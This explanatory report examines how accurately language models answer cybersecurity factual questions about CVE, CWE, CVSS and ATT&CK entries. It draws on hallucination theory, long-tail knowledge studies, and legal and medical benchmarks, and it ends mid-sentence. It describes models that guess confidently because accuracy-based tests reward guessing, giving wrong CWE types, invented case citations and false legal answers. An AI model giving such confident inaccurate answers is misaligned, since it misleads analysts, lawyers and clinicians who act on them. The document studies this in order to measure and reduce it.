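# How reliably language models answer factual questions in cybersecurity

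## The facts that security analysts work with

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it is given. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on such models. People who defend computer networks ask them factual questions, such as which weakness lies behind a vulnerability, how severe the vulnerability is, which technique an intruder used and who the intruder was. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists threat detection, the analysis of security reports and advice on defence among the uses of these models in the field. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often sounds as confident as a right one.

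Cybersecurity is a convenient field for studying such errors because many of its facts have reference numbers. Public bodies and companies keep catalogues of software flaws, the mistakes that cause them, attackers, and attackers' methods. Anyone can look up an entry and compare it with the model's answer. The catalogues overlap and refer to one another, and the easiest way to learn them is to follow a single flaw from one to the next.

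### One vulnerability through the records

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each disclosed software vulnerability an identifier. Analysts also call an entry on the list "a CVE". One entry, the CVE Program's *CVE-2018-15506* (2018), concerns BubbleUPnP, software for streaming music and video between devices on a home network. According to the entry, version 0.9 update 30 is "vulnerable to an XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack", and a remote attacker without a password can exploit it to read files on the machine, to capture a Windows login exchange and crack the password, or to relay that exchange and run commands on a Windows network. Nearly all of this information is in one paragraph of prose. The fields for product, version and type of weakness contain only "n/a", and there is no severity score. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the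 list, reserved the identifier in August 2018 and published the entry in June 2019, so the year in the identifier is not the year of publication.

XML is a text format for exchanging structured data. An XML document can define an "entity", a shorthand that the receiving program replaces with longer text, which may be stored at an address outside the document. MITRE's *CWE-611* describes how an attacker can exploit this. If the address is file:///etc/passwd, the program opens the password file of a Unix machine and pastes it into the document. If the program then repeats the document, say in an error message, the attacker can read the file. Many XML readers have a setting that turns external entities off.

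That explanation comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the types of weakness that cause vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product, while a weakness is the kind of mistake behind it, which many unrelated products can share. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contained 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). They form a tree with four levels, from the very abstract (Pillar) through Class and Base to the very specific (Variant). MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* recommends choosing a Base or a Variant wherever one fits. CWE-611, "Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference", is a Base.

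An analyst has to map the BubbleUPnP description to CWE-611. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance* uses this case as a worked example but omits the CVE number, which is given in *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for language models. The analyst ignores everything about what attackers can do once they are in, because that is technical impact, which is "rarely useful for weaknesses". That leaves the phrase about XML external entities. Searching the CWE site for that phrase or for "XXE" returns CWE-611, which lists XXE among its alternate terms.

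Alam and colleagues call this a very nuanced task, but it is one of the easier cases. In another of MITRE's examples, the description contains little more than the phrase "improper access control". A search for it finds CWE-284, which is a Pillar and far too general. The analyst then has to learn from an outside advisory that the software performs no authorization checks, and move down the tree to CWE-862, Missing Authorization. The advisory also mentions that the software numbers its files consecutively, which points to a further weakness, CWE-340, for predictable identifiers. The candidate answer changes at every step, and the analyst must already know a technical term that isn't in the description. The description and the catalogue are enough for BubbleUPnP but not for this example, and the analyst can't tell that from the form of the question.

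The CVE entry for BubbleUPnP has no CWE type or severity score. Both came from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add them to CVE entries. Intruder, a security company that republishes NVD data, credits the type, CWE-611, to an NVD address at NIST. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-15506* (2019), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the same type and a severity of 9.8 out of 10, "critical".

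The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that converts a vulnerability's properties into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight properties, and a fixed formula calculates the score from those values. Intruder lists the eight values for BubbleUPnP as a "vector string", a series of abbreviations such as AV:N, which means that the attack vector is the network.

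The eight choices are that the attack comes over a network, is not complex, needs no privileges, needs no action by a user, and has effects only within the same security boundary, and that the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case. If the attack had needed a click from a user, the formula would have given 8.8. Under the older version 2 of the standard, the same flaw scores 7.5, which is rated "high", and INCIBE lists the version 4 analysis as pending. A question about this flaw's CVSS score therefore has two correct answers, unless the person asking specifies a version.

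NIST used to try to complete every entry in this way. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST's staff completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year, they could not keep up. Since 15 April 2026, they have completed only entries that meet certain priority criteria and left the rest unscheduled (NIST, 2026). They also no longer routinely add their own score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already given one. Analysts therefore have more reason to ask a language model for a missing type or score, but fewer official answers to check its output against.

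While CVE, CWE and CVSS describe software, ATT&CK, also from MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques, known attacker groups and countermeasures. The October 2026 release covers 182 groups. Its largest part, for company networks, has 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques, arranged under 15 "tactics", the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting a first foothold. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has the full count.

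The BubbleUPnP flaw could match more than one technique, because a technique describes what an attacker did and one vulnerability can be used in several ways. If the server faces the internet, the natural choice is T1190, which MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) defines as exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system to enter a network. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, chose T1190 for another XML external entity flaw, in Adobe's online-shop software. But the password capture in the CVE description looks more like MITRE's *Forced Authentication*, in which the attacker gets a Windows machine to log in to a server the attacker controls, keeps the scrambled credentials and cracks them offline. Both matches are inferences. MITRE's T1190 page includes dozens of exploited CVEs in its examples, but not this one.

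The last record is the report that names an attacker. Neither the CVE entry for the BubbleUPnP flaw nor INCIBE's page names anyone who used it, so the example here is CVE-2019-9670, a flaw in the email software Zimbra. GCVE's *CVE-2019-9670* lists it as CWE-611, the same type as the BubbleUPnP flaw. NSA, CISA, and FBI's *Russian SVR Targets U.S. and Allied Networks* (2021), published that April, attributes exploitation of the Zimbra flaw to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and includes T1190 among the SVR's techniques. Such reports are part of threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets. The group held responsible is called a threat actor, and it usually has more than one name. The three American agencies give the names APT29, Cozy Bear and The Dukes. MITRE files the group as APT29 and lists 14 associated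 names, including NOBELIUM and Midnight Blizzard. Anyone who marks a model's answer has to accept all of these names, which is why Alam and colleagues checked each attribution by hand.

### Where analysts ask a model

Many of these questions come up in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, judges alerts and responds to attacks. Monitoring software raises an alert when, for example, a media server suddenly tries to log in to an unknown machine on the internet. An analyst must decide whether this is a fault or an intrusion, and may ask a model what the pattern usually means and which ATT&CK technique it matches. Ranking patches takes similar judgement but is slower. A network scan finds more CVEs than anyone can fix in a week, so somebody has to decide which are severe and which ones attackers already use. Analysts also give models long threat reports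 and ask for a summary or a list of techniques. During or after an incident, they may ask who was responsible.

An error at any of these points can do harm. A team can leave a vulnerability unpatched for weeks because its severity score is too low, or search for traces of a group that wasn't involved because it was given the wrong name.

Most of these tasks are knowledge-intensive, meaning that they require specialist facts that aren't in the prompt and must come from memory or a source. Alam and colleagues use the term for the tasks they set out to build. If the prompt contains the BubbleUPnP description, for example, asking for the CWE type is a knowledge-intensive question because the number 611 isn't in the text. MITRE's analyst looked it up, and a model without access to the catalogue must have learned it in training. Asking which version is affected is not knowledge-intensive, since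 the description includes the version number. Severity falls in between. The description makes clear that the attacker is remote and needs no password, but turning that into a vector string requires knowing the CVSS rules.

### Four ways to get a fact wrong

A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the record or the world. These errors have different causes and need different checks, so it helps to distinguish four types.

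Suppose an analyst asks which CVE covers the XML flaw in BubbleUPnP and a model answers CVE-2018-13416. That identifier is real, but NVD's *CVE-2018-13416 Detail* (2018) concerns a different product, Universal Media Server. The mistake would be understandable, because the two descriptions match almost word for word apart from the product. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-13415* (2018) has the same paragraph for Plex Media Server, and its *CVE-2018-13417* (2018) has it for the file-sharing program Vuze. Checking that the identifier exists would not catch the error.

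Checking whether an identifier exists catches fabricated ones. For example, a model might label an attack T1190.004, which follows ATT&CK's format for sub-techniques. But T1190 has no sub-techniques, so that identifier doesn't exist.

Facts that were once correct can become outdated. In April 2026, MITRE split the long-standing ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to the release notes in its *Updates* (2026). Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, so a model with a 2025 cutoff will keep giving the old name unless someone supplies the new one. MITRE also changes the names of weakness types, and has renamed CWE-611 three times since 2011.

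In the remaining case, the model is given the right text but misreads it. For example, given the BubbleUPnP description, it might report that the attacker needs an account, even though the description contains the word "unauthenticated". Neither more knowledge nor a newer copy of the record would have prevented this error.

Real errors are not always so easy to classify. A model that reads the same description and answers CWE-78, the type for operating-system command injection, may have relied on the words "Remote Command Execution" at the end and mistaken an effect for the cause. It could have misread the description, or it could lack knowledge of how CWE works. A test that compares only the final number with an answer key cannot distinguish between these explanations.

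### How tests turn answers into scores

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It suits questions with a single right answer, and Alam and colleagues use it for multiple-choice questions and for matching CVE descriptions to CWE types.

Marking an answer as simply right or wrong works badly when the correct answer is a list. One example describes Janicab, a malicious program for Macs that recorded sound, took screenshots, scheduled itself to run again and carried a valid Apple developer signature. The answer key lists four ATT&CK techniques. A model might return five techniques, including three from the key, and so miss one and add two that aren't in the key.

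- Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that is 0.90 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model needs both to be high to score well. Janicab used 4 of the 227 techniques in the company-network part of ATT&CK. A model that returned all 227 would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 4 in 227 and its F1 about 0.03. If the measure were accuracy over the whole catalogue, a model that returned nothing would score 98%, because it would correctly leave out the 223 techniques that Janicab did not use.

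A tester who scores many reports must also choose how to combine the results. Micro-F1 pools all the hits and misses before calculating F1, so reports with long lists of techniques weigh more. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual techniques, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one.

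## Why language models get rare and changing facts wrong

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces factual errors even when the text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. They call a plausible false statement a "hallucination." A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It keeps the main theorems and adds experiments.

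### Producing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing only valid statements should be harder than recognising them, because producing a statement means implicitly judging it against the alternatives. They make this precise by using the language model itself to judge whether statements are valid.

Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can take this test: it accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then says:

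error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the base model generates an error. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error's share of the test is only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still has to give rejected statements as much total probability as the training text does. The valid ones can receive only a little of it, so the rest goes to errors.

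Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, and the model always names a date. A calibrated model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

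The bound is useless for a yes/no question, where the term |V|/|E| equals 1 because there are as many valid answers as errors. For multiple-choice questions with four options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that the error rate is at least 1.5 times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type could reach.

The theorem assumes error-free training text, which favours the model because real text contains mistakes that a model can copy. The result depends more on the model's calibration error, δ. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training makes such simple improvements. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.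 The theorem describes pretrained models, but analysts use post-trained ones, for which it sets no minimum error rate, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues consider only arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of candidates and independently of every other question. There is no pattern to learn, so a model can only guess an answer it hasn't seen.

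How often will a question concern something the training text never mentioned? Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a text contains ten mentions of birthdays: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of three strangers once each. Three of the ten mentions are one-offs, so the estimate is that the next mention has a 30% chance of being about somebody new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

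error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data (the singleton rate), a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this minimum, especially when the training set is small. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. A matching result shows that the bound can't be raised by much, because some calibrated algorithm has an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

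The bound uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many facts are missing from it altogether. It would hold even if a model memorised every once-seen fact, so it does not imply that models get those facts wrong.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the theory, though a simulation leaves out most of what happens in a commercial model.

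The bound explains invented references to books and articles less well. Web pages, CVs and other papers mention publications many times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, which is that the model represents the facts poorly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text.

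*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, the source of the singleton argument, defines a fact as any statement that the document distribution contains, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues now define errors as falsehoods, but the older definition would matter in security. If a model correctly worked out the CWE type of a vulnerability that NIST had left unscheduled, and no document gave that type, the answer would be a hallucination under the 2024 framework.

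### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models on accuracy discourages this. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

One proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average. Abstaining still scores zero, so a model gains by answering only when p is greater than t.

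| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a guess with a 50% chance | Value of a guess with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | 0 |

With t = 0.75, the even guess gains 0.5 × 1 and loses 0.5 × 3, which makes −1. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2.)

Suppose two models each correctly identify the CWE type for 60 of 100 vulnerabilities. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model has higher accuracy, at 70% against 60%. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the second model scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the first still scores 60. For a team that patches according to the answers, 30 wrong types may well be worse than 40 missing ones.

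Something similar happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini's accuracy was higher because it was more willing to guess. When both models were told to guess and that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed, at 20.2%.

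In February 2026 the same researchers tested four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost one point. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

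Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They conclude that models keep guessing because developers select them by their scores on such tests. That is plausible, but their review shows only what the scoring rewards, not how any developer trained a model.

### Rare facts, then and now

Earlier measurements had also found that models make more errors on rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns), answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than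 55% when there were about 10,000.

Language models probably do worse on rare questions because they saw fewer relevant documents in training, not simply because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on those. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the documents the researchers sampled contained enough to answer the question, but the retraining still makes a causal link likely.

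The study also extended its trend line to larger models and estimated that BLOOM would have needed over 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times more than it had, to match people on questions about rare facts.

That forecast now looks wrong for encyclopaedia facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. A model counted as storing a fact if it could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as knowing the fact only if it also correctly answered four questions about it, two asking for the object given the subject and two the reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third.

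Models now got rare facts wrong mainly because they failed to recall facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the direction of the source text (74%) than when it followed it (82.9%). Reverse questions were no harder in multiple choice.

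*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers. Many of the questions concern computer scientists with few citations. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts can't, so a model needs parameters to store them. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall, but the best models reached only about 22–28% in the rarest tier. Those scores are low partly because Li sorted questions into tiers by which models failed them.

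One of Li's examples is Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the name but made up titles for the challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years.

Larger models therefore get more rare facts right, but they still miss some. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion and lists domain-specific and time-dependent knowledge among the persistent failures. Results for Wikipedia facts differ considerably from those for the publications of little-cited researchers, and security catalogues contain both well-known and obscure entries.

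### Four properties of security facts

**Identifiers carry almost no meaning.** A model can't infer the number 15506 from an XML flaw in a media server, or 611 from external entities. These numbers fit Li's definition of a fact that has to be stored because nothing else implies it. Picking one of the 956 weaknesses in CWE takes about 10 bits of information, slightly more than the 9 bits Li estimates for an institution's founding year.

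Error rates should still differ between CWE and CVE numbers. CWE-611 applies to many vulnerabilities and appears in discussions of them, whereas most CVE numbers belong to a single flaw that few people write about. Even so, a CVE entry is seldom a singleton. The BubbleUPnP paragraph is on the sites of the CVE Program and INCIBE, among others, so a model may have seen the same text several times in training unless the developer removed the copies. In that case, the singleton bound may barely apply to the entry, and the problem is more likely to be storage or recall.

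Researchers could test this account by sorting CVEs by how many independent documents discuss them. If the account is right, closed-book accuracy, with no source to consult, should be higher for the Zimbra flaw in the three agencies' advisory than for the BubbleUPnP flaw, and across a large sample it should rise with the number of documents. If it doesn't rise, that would be evidence against the account. The recall findings also suggest that the direction of the question matters. Catalogues list the CVE number first and then the description, so "Which CVE covers the flaw in BubbleUPnP?" should be harder than "What does CVE-2018-15506 describe?", and the gap should shrink or disappear in multiple choice.

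**Many categories are nearly identical.** Three other products have entries that closely resemble the BubbleUPnP entry, and CWE-284 and CWE-862 both concern access control. In the terms of Kalai and colleagues, valid and invalid answers are similar, so a model that distinguishes them poorly will also answer poorly. Unlike a person's birthday, the boundary between two weakness types follows a rule, which a better model can learn. If similarity causes the errors, wrong answers should cluster on the parents, children and neighbours of the right type rather than spread evenly across the catalogue.

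**One group can have many names.** The singleton theorem assumes that each fact can be written only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be written several ways. Multiple names also split the evidence, since a report on Midnight Blizzard may not mention that the group is also called APT29. A model might therefore learn a fact about the group under one name and fail to produce it under another. Asking the same questions under each name would test this, and equal accuracy for common and uncommon names would refute it.

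Listing all of a threat actor's names is probably harder still. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about rare facts for which the sources document more than one answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented answers 5% of the time on average. The best model with over a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time. The questions concern conflicting or differing accounts rather than aliases, so these results are only weak evidence of how well models would list threat actors' names.

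**Entries change after the knowledge cutoff.** The theorems assume that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text and that the answers don't change. When MITRE split "Defense Evasion", years of correct text became out of date. Repetition protects a model against errors on rare facts, but here it makes errors more likely, because the old name appears thousands of times in the training text. Calderon and colleagues left changing facts out of their test, so their high storage figures don't cover this case.

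A model has no stored answer for a vulnerability disclosed after its training cutoff, and a well-trained one might therefore abstain. For a tactic renamed after the cutoff, it has an answer that is well supported by its training data but outdated. Its confidence should therefore fall on new entries and stay high on changed ones. A test could compare the two, and if confidence fell equally on both, this part of the explanation would be wrong.

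The singleton bound itself is much harder to refute with a commercial model. Outsiders can't count the facts that appear only once in training data they haven't seen, and a defender of the theory can always attribute a surprisingly low error rate to post-training. A fair test needs either a simulation like those of Miao and Kearns or an open model with published training data.

### Ways around the argument

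Retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers, removes the main premise of the singleton argument. If the CWE page is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall the number 611. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying the right Wikipedia paragraph helped most on questions about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues reply that scoring still matters, because a model whose search finds nothing useful gains by guessing if wrong answers aren't penalized. Retrieving a current record also gives the model the new name of a renamed entry, which older training text can't supply.

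Training a model to abstain removes a different premise of the theorem, that the model is calibrated in the theorem's sense, and nobody disputes this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, and Vempala says in a talk on the paper that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero. But abstention doesn't give the analyst the missing fact, and it can look like ignorance. On Li's test, Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals. Abstention also depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which is least likely when a fact was true at the cutoff but has since changed.

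How much reasoning helps depends on the question. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. In Li's test, reasoning helped most with facts of medium obscurity and gave no benefit in the rarest tier. So reasoning may well help a model recall the number of a familiar weakness, but it should do little for the number of an obscure CVE.

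A model can also work out the answers to some security questions. If it has learned the CVSS rules, it can derive the BubbleUPnP vulnerability's score of 9.8 from the description without having seen the score. The birthday comparison does not apply to such questions, and models that reason better should make fewer errors on them even if they have memorised no more of the catalogue.

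## What tests in law and medicine found

All of these causes also occur in fields other than security. A court decision has a citation such as 569 U.S. 50, which gives the volume and page of the printed reports where the decision begins. Nobody could work out those numbers from the dispute, just as nobody could work out a CVE number from the flaw it identifies. Courts have repeatedly penalised lawyers for citing cases that a model invented, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes law as one of the best-documented fields for such failures.

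### Court cases from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on a random sample of cases from all three levels of the US federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had decided and how the decision related to another case. The models had no sources to consult, and an answer counted as an error if it conflicted with the facts. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 88%. All four models did better on well-known cases and prominent courts, which fits the theory that models are less reliable on rare facts.

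Newer models still invent citations. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers had successive ChatGPT models write documents like those that had got lawyers into trouble, which produced more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than that of the GPT-4o release of August 2024. The newer model does not necessarily know less law, because a model that cites more obscure cases has to recall harder facts. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which other decisions had typically cited more than 500 times, while the typical case in GPT-4o's documents had been cited about 105 times. Newer models also cite more cases per document. If errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would contain at least one invented case about half the time at GPT-5.1's rate.

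### Commercial tools that look cases up

Legal publishers responded with tools that use retrieval, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools, along with GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

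An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete. People with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. Another marker independently assessed 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict in 85.4% of cases.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was close to that of Lexis+ AI, largely because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were wrong. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false statement. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but when they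 gave an answer, the Westlaw and Practical Law tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a decision as good law and cited the case that overturned it as support. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss them.

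The published version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), gives the same range of 17% to 33%, but it covers products as they were in spring 2024. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. The study also did not have lawyers answer the same questions for comparison. In a separate test by the evaluation company Vals, AI products outperformed lawyers at legal research, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025).

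### Clinicians as judges

Medical studies can measure errors in real consultations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool used in 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. When a clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, the software sent the notes to GPT-4o, which returned advice on diagnosis and treatment without access to guidelines. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, sampled at random within age groups.

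The physicians found hallucinations, which the study defines as "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information", in 50 responses, or 3.4%. The largest identifiable group, 14 cases, involved misread abbreviations or drug names. In one, the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Another response flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

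Potentially harmful advice was more common than hallucinations. It appeared in 115 responses (7.8%), at least 65 of which contained nothing the reviewers called a hallucination. Most often the model recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important alternative diagnosis. A count of false statements would miss many such failures. Clinicians followed the harmful advice wholly or partly in 67 cases, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The reviewers also had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes. These ratings depend partly on the reviewer's judgement, and a single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 responses rated as major safety concerns.

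Results for newer models vary widely. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, clinicians rated 24 answers from each of five models about acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. They found factual inaccuracies in 16 of the 120 answers: none from GPT-5.4 Thinking, one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, five from Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and nine from DeepSeek-V3.2. The clinicians judged that none of the errors posed more than a low risk to patients. The samples are small, and a model with a true error rate of 10% would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in 24 answers.

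Expert review can also undercount errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators look for factual errors in medical chatbot answers, then used a language model to find more possible errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers confirmed many errors that the first annotators had missed, but the language model also missed some that the annotators had caught.

### The same test in several fields

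*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on law and medicine using the same procedure. It took 200 of its 250 legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, based its medical questions on published clinical guidelines, and added questions about research papers and programming. Each conversation ran for three turns, and the model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A second model then looked up the sources and marked a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it.

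| Model | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |

Without web search, both models did much worse in medicine than in law. Search improved their answers in medicine but helped little in law, and with it Claude did worse in law than in medicine. So even when error is defined the same way in both fields, which one is harder depends on the model and its tools. On a sample of about 120 claims about research papers, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

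For short questions from memory, the broadest comparison comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, and the score reflects this:

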